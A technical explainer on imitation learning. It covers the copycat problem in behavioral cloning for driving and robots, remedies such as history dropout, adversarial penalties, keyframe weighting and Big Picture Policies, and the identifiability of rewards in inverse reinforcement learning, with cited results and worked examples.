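| Task | Cloning, one observation | Cloning, two observations | Two observations with dropout | Adversarial method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1300 | 1750 | 830 | 2150 |
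| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 406 | 1250 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −80 | −54 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 223 | 1086 |
| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 283 | 1296 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 577 | 671 |

Dropout did worse than plain cloning with history on every task except Humanoid, where the difference was well within the variation between training runs. It even scored lower than cloning without history on five of the six tasks, though the gap was large only on Ant.

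ChauffeurNet receives the car's past positions as a separate image, so erasing them leaves the movements of other vehicles intact. The walker's earlier joint positions provide the shortcut, but they also show how fast its legs are moving. Without them, the same posture could belong to a leg swinging forward or backward, and the expert would act differently in the two cases. Erasing the car's past positions also removes ChauffeurNet's only information about the car's speed, so its prediction for the next position spreads out along the road.

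Dropout has worked better in driving. *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used nuPlan, a benchmark that scores planners from 0 to 100 on how well they predict recorded driving and how well they drive in simulation. A planner given the car's past motion scored 90 on prediction but at best 61 on driving, while one given only the car's current position and heading scored 81 on prediction and 86 on driving.

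Current speed, acceleration and steering angle can also reveal the last action. When Cheng and colleagues hid each of these variables with a probability of 75% during training, the driving score rose from 83.2 to 86.5 in traffic that replayed the recordings, and from 74.8 to 80.6 in traffic that reacted to the car. In the replayed traffic, hiding the variables at random was hardly better than leaving them out altogether. The advantage was clearer on a set of harder scenarios, where random hiding scored 72.7 and leaving them out scored 68.4.

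The benefit doesn't appear everywhere. Chuang and colleagues found that, in the CARLA driving simulator, dropout performed much like plain cloning with history. Sobol Mark and colleagues attribute the inconsistent results of such methods to training data that cover too few of the possible histories.

### Removing only what the next action doesn't share

The adversarial method in the table is more selective. Wen and colleagues split the policy into an encoder, which turns the observation history into a short numerical summary, and a decoder, which predicts the next action from that summary. A third network, the adversary, predicts the previous action from the same summary. The encoder is trained to produce summaries that help the decoder but not the adversary.

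Hiding everything about the previous action would go too far, because the next action is usually almost the same. Wen and colleagues therefore give the adversary the expert's next action as well. Whatever the two actions have in common, the adversary already knows, so the encoder can't hurt it by hiding that part. The encoder and decoder minimize

(error in predicting the next action) − α · (adversary's error in predicting the previous action)

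where α sets the strength of the penalty. A further term, called an information bottleneck, charges the encoder for all the information it passes on.

In the traffic light example, the first two terms can be calculated by counting errors over the 100 steps. If the summary contains the previous action, the decoder makes 1 error and the adversary makes none, so the total is 1. If the summary contains the color of the light, the decoder makes 5 errors. The adversary predicts that the previous action was the same as the next one and is wrong only at step 61, so the total is 5 − α. The summary with the color of the light therefore has the lower total when α exceeds 4.

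If the adversary weren't given the next action, it could use the color of the light to predict the previous action with about 6 errors, compared with 39 if the summary were empty. With α above about 1.1, the encoder would then do best to discard the color, leaving the car with no signal for when to go. When the adversary has the next action, discarding the color gains nothing. The method also suits a driver who steers smoothly, because a summary containing exactly her next action would give the adversary no new information, even if that action depended heavily on her last one.

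The full method achieved higher reward than plain cloning on all six tasks, although it fitted held-out demonstrations worse on every task, slightly on some and considerably on others. On Hopper, the reward rose from 293 to 1086, slightly above DAgger's reward with 100 expert queries. The method's actions also became harder to predict from its past actions on every task. On Walker2d and Reacher, they became harder to predict than the expert's, so the method may have removed some legitimate dependence on the past.

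With the information bottleneck but without the adversary, the policy scored 2030 on Ant and 1260 on HalfCheetah, about as much as with the full method. On Hopper it scored only 473, so the adversary clearly mattered there. Wen and colleagues report no significant improvement with image inputs. Chuang and colleagues later tested the method on HalfCheetah with images, and it scored 270, compared with 615 for plain cloning.

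Seo, Hwang and colleagues, in *Regularized Behavior Cloning for Blocking the Leakage of Past Action Information*, tested the adversarial method again on four of the bodies and a driving task. It clearly beat plain cloning on Walker2d but not consistently elsewhere. They attribute this to the adversary, because if it is bad at finding the previous action, the summary can contain plenty of information about that action without being penalized.

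Seo and colleagues replaced the adversary with a statistic, computed directly from the data, that measures how much the summary reveals about the previous action beyond what the next action reveals. Their version had a higher average score than cloning in all nine settings. The gain was large on Walker2d with two observations (79.8 against 53.0) and negligible on Ant with four (64.6 against 64.4). But they chose the penalty's strength by looking at the scores, and they acknowledge that the right strength is hard to find from recordings alone.

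### What dropout and the penalties each contributed

Bansal and colleagues compared five versions of ChauffeurNet, all of which used past-motion dropout. Every version, including the one with dropout alone, did well in simple tests with stop signs, red lights and lane following. This is consistent with dropout preventing copying, but we can't tell how much it contributed because no version without dropout was tested.

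The other versions added three things, the first of which was perturbed examples. To make these, Bansal and colleagues shifted the midpoint of a recorded path by up to half a meter in each direction, turned the car by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth path back to the original course. They kept perturbed paths that hit another vehicle or left the road, because the recordings contained no real collisions.

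The next addition was a set of environment losses. The collision loss sums the predicted probabilities that the car will cover each map point occupied by another object. A similar loss penalizes leaving the road, and a third penalizes departing from the shape of the recorded path. The set also includes two side tasks, predicting where other objects will go and which areas are road.

Finally, they reduced the influence of imitation, either by halving the weight of the imitation losses or by turning off those losses for a random half of the examples. They call the second method imitation dropout, although it hides no inputs.

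| Training | Collisions with a parked car | Recovery after starting off course |
|---|---|---|
| Past-motion dropout alone | About half | Never |
| Plus perturbed examples | About half | At least half |
| Plus environment losses | About half | At least half |
| Plus imitation at half weight | About half | Always |
| Plus imitation dropout instead | 10% | Always |

Each test had 20 scenarios. The failure to recover probably has little to do with copying. Expert drivers seldom drift off course, so the recordings contained few examples of how to get back, and hiding the history added none. With the perturbed examples, the network did learn to recover, at least at lower speeds.

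Adding explicit penalties for unwanted outcomes made little visible difference at first. The penalties seem to have mattered only once the imitation losses had less weight. Halving those losses and switching them off half the time give them the same average weight, but only the second method taught the car to steer around the parked vehicle. Perhaps the network needed some examples in which it wasn't penalized for leaving the expert's path. But the version trained this way was too aggressive when it came up fast behind a slow car. It sometimes tried to pass and grazed the edge of the road, while the version with half-weight imitation did better.

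The version with imitation dropout drove better than the version with dropout alone, which never recovered. But the version with dropout alone predicted the expert's path more accurately on 10,000 held-out examples, so an engineer who chose between them by their fit to recordings would have picked it.

Penalties also have a weakness, since they teach a car what to avoid but not where to go. In *CarPlanner*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a planner on nuPlan. When the reward consisted only of penalties for collisions and leaving the road, the car tended to stay where it was and scored 33 out of 100 for progress. Adding a reward for staying close to the expert's path raised the score to 95, so the car still depended on the expert's example to make progress.

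Zhang and colleagues also provide the comparison that ChauffeurNet lacks. Randomly hiding the car's past positions and current speed raised the driving score of an imitation-trained planner slightly, from 91.5 to 92.7, but lowered that of the planner trained by reinforcement learning from 94.1 to 89.5. They argue that training on reward already teaches a planner which inputs matter, so hiding the history mainly makes it harder to estimate future reward.

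### Taking away the stop sign

Bansal and colleagues checked whether the version with imitation dropout responded to the right things by running it through 20 simulated scenarios with the stop sign drawn on the map and again with the sign left out. They did the same in 20 scenarios with and without other vehicles. The car behaved correctly every time.

This test is a targeted intervention on the learner, and it rules out the failure that Bansal and colleagues feared. The car was driving itself, so its trail showed no slowing until the policy slowed it down. A policy that slowed only when the points in the trail were already bunched would have driven through in both conditions. But the test doesn't show that dropout was responsible. It also doesn't show how much the trail still influenced the car, because nobody altered the trail.

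Chuang and colleagues ran the complementary test on their CARLA policies, keeping the current image and changing the history. They took recorded moments when the car was moving and the policy would have kept it moving, then replaced every earlier frame with a copy of the current one so that the car appeared to be standing still. The policy trained by ordinary behavioral cloning switched to stopping in 41% of these cases, although nothing in the scene required it. A network they had designed to resist copying switched in 16%.

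Zhou, Shi and Li (2025), in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, propose changing the destination instead. They argue that tests on recorded driving can't expose copying. Their benchmark gives a planner the same one second of past motion with several possible destinations, such as one reached by turning left and another by going straight. A planner that merely extends its past path will miss most of them.

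In the stop sign test, driving on counts as correct when the sign is missing. But a driver who stops to avoid hitting cross traffic might slow down at a blind junction even if someone had knocked the sign over.

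## Giving more weight to the moments when the expert changes action

Dropout and the adversarial penalty both keep information from the policy, and a walking robot needs some of that information to move. An engineer can instead give the policy the full history and change how much each error counts in training. At the traffic light, the policy that repeats its previous action makes its only error at step 61, so giving that error more weight increases the training loss for copying. In *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021) used this idea to build a method that trains only on recordings.

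### When copying has the lower loss

Step 61 is a changepoint, a moment at which the expert's previous actions are a poor guide to its next one. Let ε be the share of changepoints in the demonstrations. To keep the algebra simple, Wen and colleagues suppose that the best possible copycat has a squared error of 1 at every changepoint and 0 everywhere else, so its average training error is ε. Let m be the training error of the policy that would earn the most reward. In practice m is above zero, because images are hard to read, demonstrations contain noise, and the network may be unable to represent the expert's rule. Training looks for the lowest error, so it favors the copycat whenever

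ε < m

Copying is more likely when actions are strongly correlated, which makes ε smaller, and when images are difficult, which makes m larger. Wen and colleagues concede that the argument isn't rigorous, because a third policy might fit the demonstrations better than the copycat and also earn more reward.

Suppose 1% of frames are changepoints and the better policy has an error of 0.03 on every frame. The copycat's loss is 0.01, so training favors it. Now count each changepoint w times and divide by the total weight. The copycat's loss becomes

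0.01w / (0.99 + 0.01w)

With w = 5 this is 0.05/1.04, or about 0.048. The better policy has the same error on every frame, so its loss is still 0.03 and training now favors it. The two losses are equal when w is about 3.1.

That break-even point assumes the better policy's error is the same on every frame, which is optimistic because changepoints are probably harder. If its average error is still 0.03 but its error at changepoints is 0.5, a weight of 5 only produces a tie.

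Weighting can also help the car with the unreliable camera, which never pulled away because a report of green after "brake" was followed by "throttle" in only 24% of cases. Counting step 61 five times raises that share to 4.75/7.75, or 61%, and the car pulls away. Raising it to 93%, the correct figure on the car's own run, would take a weight of 40, which is the weight Spencer and colleagues' method gives the step.

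### Scoring each frame

Nobody hands the engineer a list of changepoints, so the method has to find them:

1. Train a small two-layer network ψ to predict the expert's next action from its previous actions alone. This network is a deliberate copycat.
2. Compute its squared error on every frame. This is the action prediction error, APE_t = (ψ(a_{t−1}, a_{t−2}, …) − a_t)².
3. Turn the score into a weight w_t that never falls as the error rises. In the driving experiments, the top 10% of frames had a weight of 5 and all others a weight of 1.
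4. Train the policy π on the full observation history by minimizing the sum of w_t · (π(o_{t−H}, …, o_t) − a_t)².

With a small dataset, the network should score only frames it hasn't trained on; otherwise it could memorize the changepoints. Scoring took less than 15 minutes even on the largest dataset, and the finished policy runs exactly like an ordinary cloned policy.

A changepoint is a change of action that the previous actions don't predict, so an action can change without being a changepoint. When the smooth driver described earlier enters a bend, each increase in the wheel's angle is nine tenths of the one before, so a network that sees the last two angles can predict every angle except the first. The score therefore peaks once, at the start of the bend, and stays low while the wheel keeps turning.

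### Results in driving and on simulated robots

Wen and colleagues compared the remedies on the hardest version of a standard test in the CARLA simulator, with dense traffic and many pedestrians. The policies learned from 100 hours of driving by a program that could read the simulator's internal state. Policies that used a history received six earlier frames. Every method also used side cameras, disturbances added to the expert's driving, and an extra speed-prediction task meant to reduce the inertia problem, so the table shows what each remedy adds to these measures. Collisions are totals over 100 test episodes.

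| Method | Success, speed given | Collisions, speed given | Success, speed withheld | Collisions, speed withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single frame | 42.7% | 48 | 9.2% | 85 |
| Plain history | 33.0% | 52 | 25.7% | 61 |
| History with dropout | 34.0% | 60 | 25.3% | 67 |
| History with adversarial penalty | 35.7% | 50 | 27.4% | 59 |
| DAgger, 120,000 queries | 35.2% | 60 | 28.3% | 63 |
| Keyframe weighting | 43.4% | 43 | 36.8% | 45 |

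Weighting raised success by ten percentage points over the same history-based policy without weighting, while no other remedy gained as much as three. But a policy that saw only a single frame did about as well as the weighted one, so when the policies were given the speed, weighting only undid the harm caused by the history. The speed reading already supplies most of what a driver would want from earlier frames. When Wen and colleagues withheld it, the single-frame policy's performance fell sharply and weighting was clearly the best method.

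DAgger's result is surprising, since it trained on the expert's labels for states its own policy visited. That policy drove faster than the weighted one and crashed more. Perhaps 120,000 labels were too few to outweigh 100 hours of recordings in which copying the previous action works.

The choice of frames mattered more than reweighting itself. When the policy was given the speed, upweighting the frames picked by a general-purpose changepoint detector led to 28.7% success, and upweighting rare kinds of action led to 20.3%. Boosting, which upweights the frames the current policy gets wrong, led to 3.0%. All three did worse than a policy that used history without reweighting.

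Wen and colleagues tried several settings for the threshold and weight and kept those that earned the most reward in the simulator, so the tuning was not offline even though the training is. The weight did not have to be exact, since weights of 4, 5 and 6 led to success rates of 41.9%, 43.4% and 41.3%.

The errors on held-out recordings partly agree with the inequality. When the policy was given the speed, weighting lowered the error at changepoints from 0.048 to 0.037, raised it on all other frames from 0.010 to 0.013, and left the overall error slightly higher, as expected. But when the speed was withheld, the weighted policy had the lower error on both kinds of frame. Even its unweighted training error was lower than the plain policy's (0.017 against 0.022), although plain training minimizes that error directly. The inequality can't explain this case, because the plain policy drove worse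 and also had the higher loss. Wen and colleagues suggest that ordinary training got stuck in a shortcut and that the weights helped the optimizer avoid it.

They also tested three of the simulated bodies with camera images in place of joint positions, two frames at a time:

| Task | Plain history | Keyframe weighting | DAgger, 100 queries | DAgger, 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 740 | 951 | 745 | 1034 |
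| HalfCheetah | 615 | 819 | 936 | 822 |
| Walker2d | 614 | 769 | 598 | 699 |

With 1,000 queries, DAgger caught up. In Wen and colleagues' figures, it is ahead on Hopper, level on HalfCheetah and behind on Walker2d, with gaps no larger than the variation between training runs, although they write that it did marginally better on all three tasks. The weights in these tests rose smoothly with the score. When they used the two-level weights from the driving test instead, the reward on HalfCheetah fell to 470, below that of plain cloning.

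If the weights rise too steeply, the policy learns too little from ordinary frames. With a very high weight on changepoints, a driving policy sometimes couldn't stay in its lane. Noisy labels are another danger. If a demonstrator's hand slips, the copycat network can't predict the slip, so the slip gets the same extra weight as a response to a green light. Wen and colleagues did not run into this problem, but their experts were programs, which don't make this kind of mistake.

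### Moments that matter although nothing changes

Suppose a driver has stopped for a pedestrian and holds the brake for four seconds while he crosses. Her action stays the same, so every frame after the first has a score near zero, although releasing the brake in any of them could kill him. A copycat would also hold the brake, so these frames need no extra weight to discourage copying, but they lose influence when other frames are given more. If 10% of the frames count five times as much, the other 90% carry only 64% of the total weight. Unimportant actions can also get high scores, since a person steering a robot arm may shift it about in empty space for no reason.

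Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, score each moment by the harm a small error would do there. They freeze a cloned policy and use reinforcement learning to train an adversary that nudges its actions so that the task fails. A second network, Q, learns how likely failure is after each action. The score of state s is

C(s) = max over δ of Q(s, a + δ) − Q(s, a)

where a is the expert's action and δ is any nudge within a fixed small limit. When a robot picks up a hammer, this score peaks as the gripper lines up with the handle, before it has touched anything. The size of the robot's movements, by contrast, jumps at every transition between phases of the task, including harmless ones.

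Weighting by this score raised average success on four simulated tasks from 48.5% to 61.5%. On a real robot, success rose from 56% to 76% at stacking cubes and from 56% to 88% at hanging up a roll of tape. It didn't help with inserting a peg, where the policy was already accurate at the critical moments. Ciftci and colleagues did not compare their score with action prediction error. Their score also takes more work to obtain, because the robot has to practice, fail and receive a signal, absent from expert recordings, that distinguishes success from failure.

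Keeping some uneventful frames also helps a policy learn when to act. Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Apprentice*, trained an agent to play nine browser games from recordings in which the expert program did nothing on 93.2% of steps. The steps just before a jump show that it is still too early to jump, but a copycat network predicts them perfectly, so they would get no extra weight from it. Zhou and colleagues reduced the weight of each waiting step with its distance from the nearest active step, down to a fixed minimum. The success rate was 43.3%, compared with 36.7% when all steps counted equally and 37.8% without the minimum.

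In a later stage, the expert program also labeled the states the agent reached, and labels got more weight in states where the agent could make fewer wrong moves and still succeed. The agent succeeded in 57.8% of episodes with this weighting and 40.6% without it, so weighting can supplement expert queries as well as replace them.

*Beyond State-as-Action* (2026) weights frames when fine-tuning robots for jobs such as cable insertion, and keeps every weight at 1 or above. Ordinary frames therefore contribute no less to the loss than they would without weighting, though their share of it shrinks.

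### The coverage argument

Reweighting can only emphasize situations that the demonstrations contain. Sobol Mark and colleagues argue that, with long histories, the demonstrations contain far too few of the possible situations. If each moment could go just three ways, there would be 243 possible histories of five moments and about 59,000 of ten. Skilled demonstrators produce only a narrow selection of these, and a robot that fumbles once already has a history outside that selection.

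Sobol Mark and colleagues' most striking evidence comes from a simulated robot that has to type the password 1112134 on nine buttons, whose positions change every episode. Knowing the last digit isn't enough, since a 1 may be followed by a 1, a 2 or a 3. A policy with plain history entered 55.5% of the digits correctly, a figure the paper calls a success rate. They then trained the network to also predict how many buttons it had pressed so far, which should have been an ideal training signal because this count is exactly the information the policy needs.

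The score fell to 19.0%. The network got better at counting on expert recordings, but on its own runs its counting accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, little better than a random guess among seven possibilities. On the recordings, a network could estimate the count from cues such as the time elapsed or the rhythm of the arm's movements. These cues fail as soon as the robot hesitates or misses a button, and the additional signal rewarded the network for relying on them.

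Sobol Mark and colleagues conclude that the limiting factor is coverage, not the architecture or the training objective. Their experiment covers only one task and one kind of network, so it can't establish that in general. It does show that adding a correct label to every expert frame can make a policy perform worse on its own runs. A direct test of the coverage explanation would attach the same labels to the learner's own histories, as DAgger does with actions, but the paper doesn't include one.

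### Predicting further ahead, or backward

The policy with plain history reached 55.5% partly because it used action chunking, in which a policy predicts a sequence of future actions at once, here 50. The previous action is a good guess for the next one but usually a poor guess for the fiftieth. When Sobol Mark and colleagues shortened the predicted sequence to ten actions, the score dropped sharply. A policy trained on sequences of 50 still did much better than one trained on sequences of ten, even when it carried out only ten actions before predicting again, so the benefit comes mainly from training on longer sequences.

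Chunking would hardly help at the traffic light. Suppose the policy predicts ten steps at a time. Before the light changes, neither copying the last action nor watching the light can predict that the car will soon accelerate, so both rules make the same errors. Their predictions differ only on the sequence that begins at step 61, which is still about one sequence in a hundred. The password task is different because the robot can see where the next button is and plan the movement in advance.

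Torne and colleagues extend the prediction backward with past-token prediction, which requires the policy to output its past actions along with the future ones. The method is meant for diffusion policies, whose actions depended on the past far less than the expert's did. It raised that dependence to about the expert's level, which seems odd for a remedy for copying. On four real tasks that require memory, average success was 70%, compared with 15% for policies without a history. Policies with a history but without past-token prediction almost never succeeded on three of the four.

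Later tests found less consistent benefits. Agarwal and colleagues saw no clear gain from past-token prediction alone and traced part of the improvement to Torne and colleagues' decision to train the image-processing part of the network on short histories and then freeze it. When Sobol Mark and colleagues tried freezing without past-token prediction, their password score fell from 55.5% to 43.5%. They also suggest that predicting past actions works only on some tasks because remembering a movement doesn't always reveal what happened. For example, a robot arm withdraws from a drawer in the same way whether the drawer was empty or the gripper missed the key.

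### Big Picture Policies

Sobol Mark and colleagues' own remedy, Big Picture Policies (BPP), changes the policy's input rather than the loss. The policy receives the current observation and a few selected past frames, each marking an event that matters for the task, such as a drawer opening. They also call these frames keyframes, but they use them as inputs instead of giving their errors more weight in the loss.

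The engineer first writes a short definition of the event. Once a second, a vision-language model (a model that answers questions about images) checks the current and previous frames to determine whether the event has happened. If it detects the event several times in a row, the system keeps only the first frame. Each answer takes three to five seconds, so during training the policy doesn't receive a selected frame until three seconds after the event.

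Suppose a robot has to put two spoonfuls of sugar in a cup and misses the sugar twice along the way. Its full history resembles no demonstration, but its selected frames still show one spoonful going into the cup, as in any demonstration at that stage. BPP thus maps many unfamiliar histories onto a few familiar inputs. The delay probably discourages copying as well, because the policy can no longer infer its last movement from two successive images.

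The researchers tested BPP on a two-armed robot. It had to find keys in one of six drawers, move exactly two handfuls of marshmallows and press a button, swap two mugs at a coffee machine, and take apart a stack of three pieces and rebuild it in the same order.

| Task | BPP | Past-token prediction | Plain history | Current observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the keys | 33.3% | 0% | 0% | 11.1% |
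| Moving marshmallows | 65% | 35% | 25% | 40% |
| Swapping mugs | 60% | 40% | 5% | 0% |
| Stacking puzzle (share completed) | 56% | 52% | 21% | 6.5% |

BPP did best on every task, but the samples are small. It succeeded in six of 18 attempts on the drawer task. On the stacking puzzle, BPP and past-token prediction each finished the whole task twice in 18 attempts, so the four-point gap there means little. The plain-history policy failed in ways that look more like copying. On the marshmallow task, it sometimes made the motion of dropping marshmallows with an empty gripper, apparently replaying a demonstration regardless of what was in front of it.

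### Replies from later work

More data can work as well as selecting frames. Sobol Mark and colleagues collected 900 demonstrations of the mug task and found that a policy using plain history at first got worse as they added data, but eventually matched BPP. This result supports their claim about coverage but weakens the case for selecting frames.

Agarwal and colleagues taught a different robot the marshmallow task with only 100 demonstrations, compared with 250 for BPP. The robot used a plain history of 92 observations, with no selected frames, and succeeded in most of its trials. The robots and setups differ, so the two results don't strictly conflict. In a simulated task where a robot pushes a block to the center and later returns it, policies with long histories and few demonstrations usually failed at the pushing. Those that managed to push the block mostly remembered where to return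 it.

When demonstrations were scarce, Agarwal and colleagues got better results by varying the length of the history during training, a method related to history dropout. On several tasks, this raised success to between 1.25 and 2 times that of the best policy trained only on long histories. Some of the shortfall that Sobol Mark and colleagues attribute to coverage can therefore be recovered without new data.

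Selected frames can also cause problems. *Workspace Models* (Dashora, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model only during training, to mark the important parts of past images, and trains a small network to compress the whole history into a summary that preserves them. It averaged 91.5% success across three simulated tasks and one real one, compared with 66.8% for the paper's own version of frame selection. In two of the simulated tasks, every failure of the frame-selecting policy was a failure of control, such as going to the correct drawer and then missing the handle.

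Dashora and colleagues attribute this partly to the narrow range of inputs. Even with perfectly timed frames in both training and testing, the policy did worse than when they randomly shifted the training frames by a moderate amount, though larger shifts made it worse again. Training only on perfectly timed frames apparently leaves the policy sensitive to small irregularities, which is another form of the coverage problem that BPP was supposed to solve.

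*ReMem-VLA* (2026) argues that using only a handful of frames omits essential details and makes the robot dependent on an outside model. *KEMO* (2026) also uses selected frames, but it detects events from the robot's own motion and visible changes in the scene.

### What the recordings cannot supply

Weighting, dropout, adversarial penalties and additional prediction tasks all influence which policy training selects, but none of them adds new situations to the data. They can help when the demonstrations contain the decisive moment and training gives it too little weight, as at step 61, but not when the moment is missing.

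After weighting, the car with the unreliable camera pulls away whenever the camera reports green. The camera misreads about three of the 60 red frames, so the car will probably start while the light is red. Its previous action is then "throttle," and every frame in the demonstration with a previous "throttle" is also labeled "throttle," including the two or so in which the camera wrongly reports red. A policy that uses both inputs will therefore keep driving through the red light. No choice of weights can teach it to brake, because no frame shows a moving car that should stop. If the expert labeled this run, the data would contain dozens of such frames.

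BPP makes up for the lack of data with the engineer's knowledge of which events matter, so the policy depends on how well she describes them. For the marshmallow task, the vision-language model was instructed to report a drop if the gripper was open above the red bowl and had been closed before. An empty gripper also meets that description, and in some failed trials the model counted an empty-handed drop as a handful, so the robot pressed the button too early.

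## What it would take to pass on the expert's objective

A policy that stops at every red light and counts every spoonful of sugar may share only the expert's actions. There are at least four things a learner might share with an expert, and sharing one doesn't guarantee sharing the others.

### Four things to share

| What the learner shares | What has to hold | Remedies that aim at it |
|---|---|---|
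| Actions on the states met | Both act alike in the states that come up | Cloning, history dropout and keyframe weighting (on the expert's states), DAgger (on the learner's) |
| Actions on all states | Both act alike in every state the world allows | Searching for the inputs that cause the expert's action |
| Average reward | Both earn the same reward per run | Scoring candidates by reward; value equivalence |
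| Objective | Both rank outcomes alike, in this world and in altered ones | None of the remedies so far |

Agreement on every state guarantees the same average reward, but only while the world stays the same. The reverse doesn't hold, since a driver who takes another route home may arrive just as safely and quickly. Sharing an objective guarantees none of the other three. A learner driver may want exactly what her instructor wants and still stall the car. (The reward function that ADVISOR uses comes from the engineer, not the expert.)

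A learner can match the expert's average reward without knowing what the reward is. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) assumes that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and distance to the next car, with unknown weights. If the learner matches the expert's average amount of each feature, both earn the same average reward whatever the weights are. Abbeel and Ng show that their algorithm performs nearly as well as the expert, though it may never recover the expert's reward function. This result depends on knowing the features. In a driving example, *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that when the reward function is unknown, demonstrations alone don't determine how much reward a policy would earn.

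Passing on the expert's objective also requires defining when two objectives are the same. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) call two reward functions behaviorally equivalent if they lead to the same optimal policies in every possible environment with the same states. For rewards that depend only on the state, they prove that this happens exactly when one function equals the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant, so counting rewards in cents instead of dollars doesn't change which policies are optimal.

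### A fork in the road

An expert stands at B and makes one move, left to A or right to C. Ruth and Karl both value C at 1, but Ruth values A at 0 and Karl values it at 0.5. Both go right, so they share the same complete table of actions, which has one row, "at B, go right." An engineer can't discover the difference in their values by asking them what to do at B, no matter how many times he asks.

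Now someone closes the road to C, so the only choices are going to A or staying at B for a reward of 0. Karl goes left, while Ruth is indifferent between the two.

| World | Ruth | Karl |
|---|---|---|
| Both roads open | Right | Right |
| Road to C closed | Left or stay | Left |
| Road to C closed, moving costs 0.1 | Stay | Left |
| Right reaches C only 40% of the time, otherwise nothing | Right | Left |

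If the expert answers "stay" or "either" when the road is closed, that one query rules out Karl's reward. The answer "left" is less conclusive, because Ruth might choose left arbitrarily. A toll of 0.1 removes the doubt, since Ruth then stays and Karl still goes left. A learner that copied the one row would keep pushing right against the barrier, whichever expert it copied.

The engineer could count the closed road as another state and give it its own row. The table would then distinguish Ruth from Karl, but only because it would now cover two worlds. "All states" means all the states that a particular world allows, so a table for one world may not show what the expert would do in another.

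### What the expert sees and what she can get

An engineer could run targeted interventions at the fork by repainting the signpost or replacing the expert's record of the last turn. If Ruth and Karl still go right, the changed input doesn't cause their choice. Such tests could reveal the whole causal graph, and that graph could be the same for both of them.

Varying the inputs identifies what the expert attends to. To help identify what she wants, an engineer can vary the outcomes available to her by closing a road, charging a toll or making an outcome uncertain. Suppose one driver stops at red lights to avoid collisions and another stops to avoid fines. To tell them apart, the engineer needs a junction with an enforcement camera and no cross traffic, or one with cross traffic and no enforcement.

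The two kinds of experiment overlap, because the expert has to know that her options have changed. If Ruth hasn't heard about the closure, she sets off to the right as usual. If a false sign persuades her that the road is closed, her choice is as informative as it would be at a real barrier. What the engineer can learn about Ruth's objective from her choice depends on what Ruth believes each action will do.

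### The rewards that fit a perfect expert

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer an expert's reward function from her behavior. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which rewards are consistent with a given policy. Their result assumes that:

- there are finitely many states, and the reward depends only on the state;
- the engineer knows how actions change the state;
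- the engineer knows the expert's entire policy, and that policy is optimal.

Let R be the list of rewards, one per state, and let γ be the discount factor, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count less. P_π is the table of probabilities of moving between states under the expert's policy, and P_a is the same table for always taking action a. The policy is optimal if and only if, for every action a,

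(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward the expert collects from each state onward. The inequality therefore requires that no single departure from her policy leads, on average, to better states.

At the fork, this means that C must be worth at least as much as A. Ruth's and Karl's rewards both satisfy this condition, and so does a reward of zero everywhere, because it makes all actions equally good. Ng and Russell therefore added a rule of thumb that chooses the reward under which the expert's actions beat the alternatives by the widest margin, with a preference for rewards that are mostly zero. If rewards must lie between 0 and 1, this rule sets A to 0 whether the engineer has watched Ruth or Karl, so it would be wrong about Karl however long she watched him.

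Some differences between rewards never matter. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied reward shaping, in which an engineer adds extra rewards to help a learner along. Take any function Φ, called a potential, that assigns a number to each state, with zero for states where the run ends. The shaped reward is

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

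where s′ is the state that follows s. Over a whole run, each intermediate potential enters once with a plus and once with a minus, and these terms cancel. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state, and no action can change it. Shaping therefore preserves the optimal policies whatever the dynamics, meaning the rules by which actions lead to new states. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number, any other change can alter the optimal policy unless the engineer makes further assumptions about the environment.

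Karl's reward differs from Ruth's only in adding 0.5 to A. Shaping couldn't produce this difference, because the run ends after one move and shaping would subtract the same Φ(B) from every option.

### Experts who sometimes slip

An expert who occasionally takes the worse option reveals more about her objective. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) assume an expert who chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/λ), where Q is the action's long-run value and λ measures how random her choices are. With λ = 0.25, Ruth chooses right over left at odds of e⁴ to 1, or about 55 to 1, and Karl at odds of e² to 1, or about 7 to 1. An engineer who knows λ can therefore tell them apart, given enough observations at the open fork.

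But suppose Lena values C at 0.5 and A at 0. The gap between her two options is the same as Karl's, so she also goes right with odds of 7 to 1. If the road to C closes, Lena is indifferent between A and staying, while Karl chooses A over staying with odds of 7 to 1. Their choices at the open fork can't reveal this difference, however many we observe.

Cao and colleagues prove that this happens in every such environment. For any policy π that gives each action a positive probability, and any function v from states to numbers, there is exactly one reward that makes π optimal and v the value of each state:

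f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

Here T(s′ | s, a) is the probability of reaching s′ from s by action a. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers, one for each action in each state. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy provides only n(k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n undetermined. At the fork, the undetermined number is v(B), which is 0.5 higher for Karl than for Lena.

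The theorem assumes that the environment is finite and that the engineer knows its dynamics, the discount factor and λ. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to general state and action spaces, including continuous ones. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives an exception in which the policy can determine the reward up to a constant. The reward must depend only on the state, and the environment's dynamics must rule out every non-constant shaping term that also depends only on the state.

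### When the ambiguity does harm

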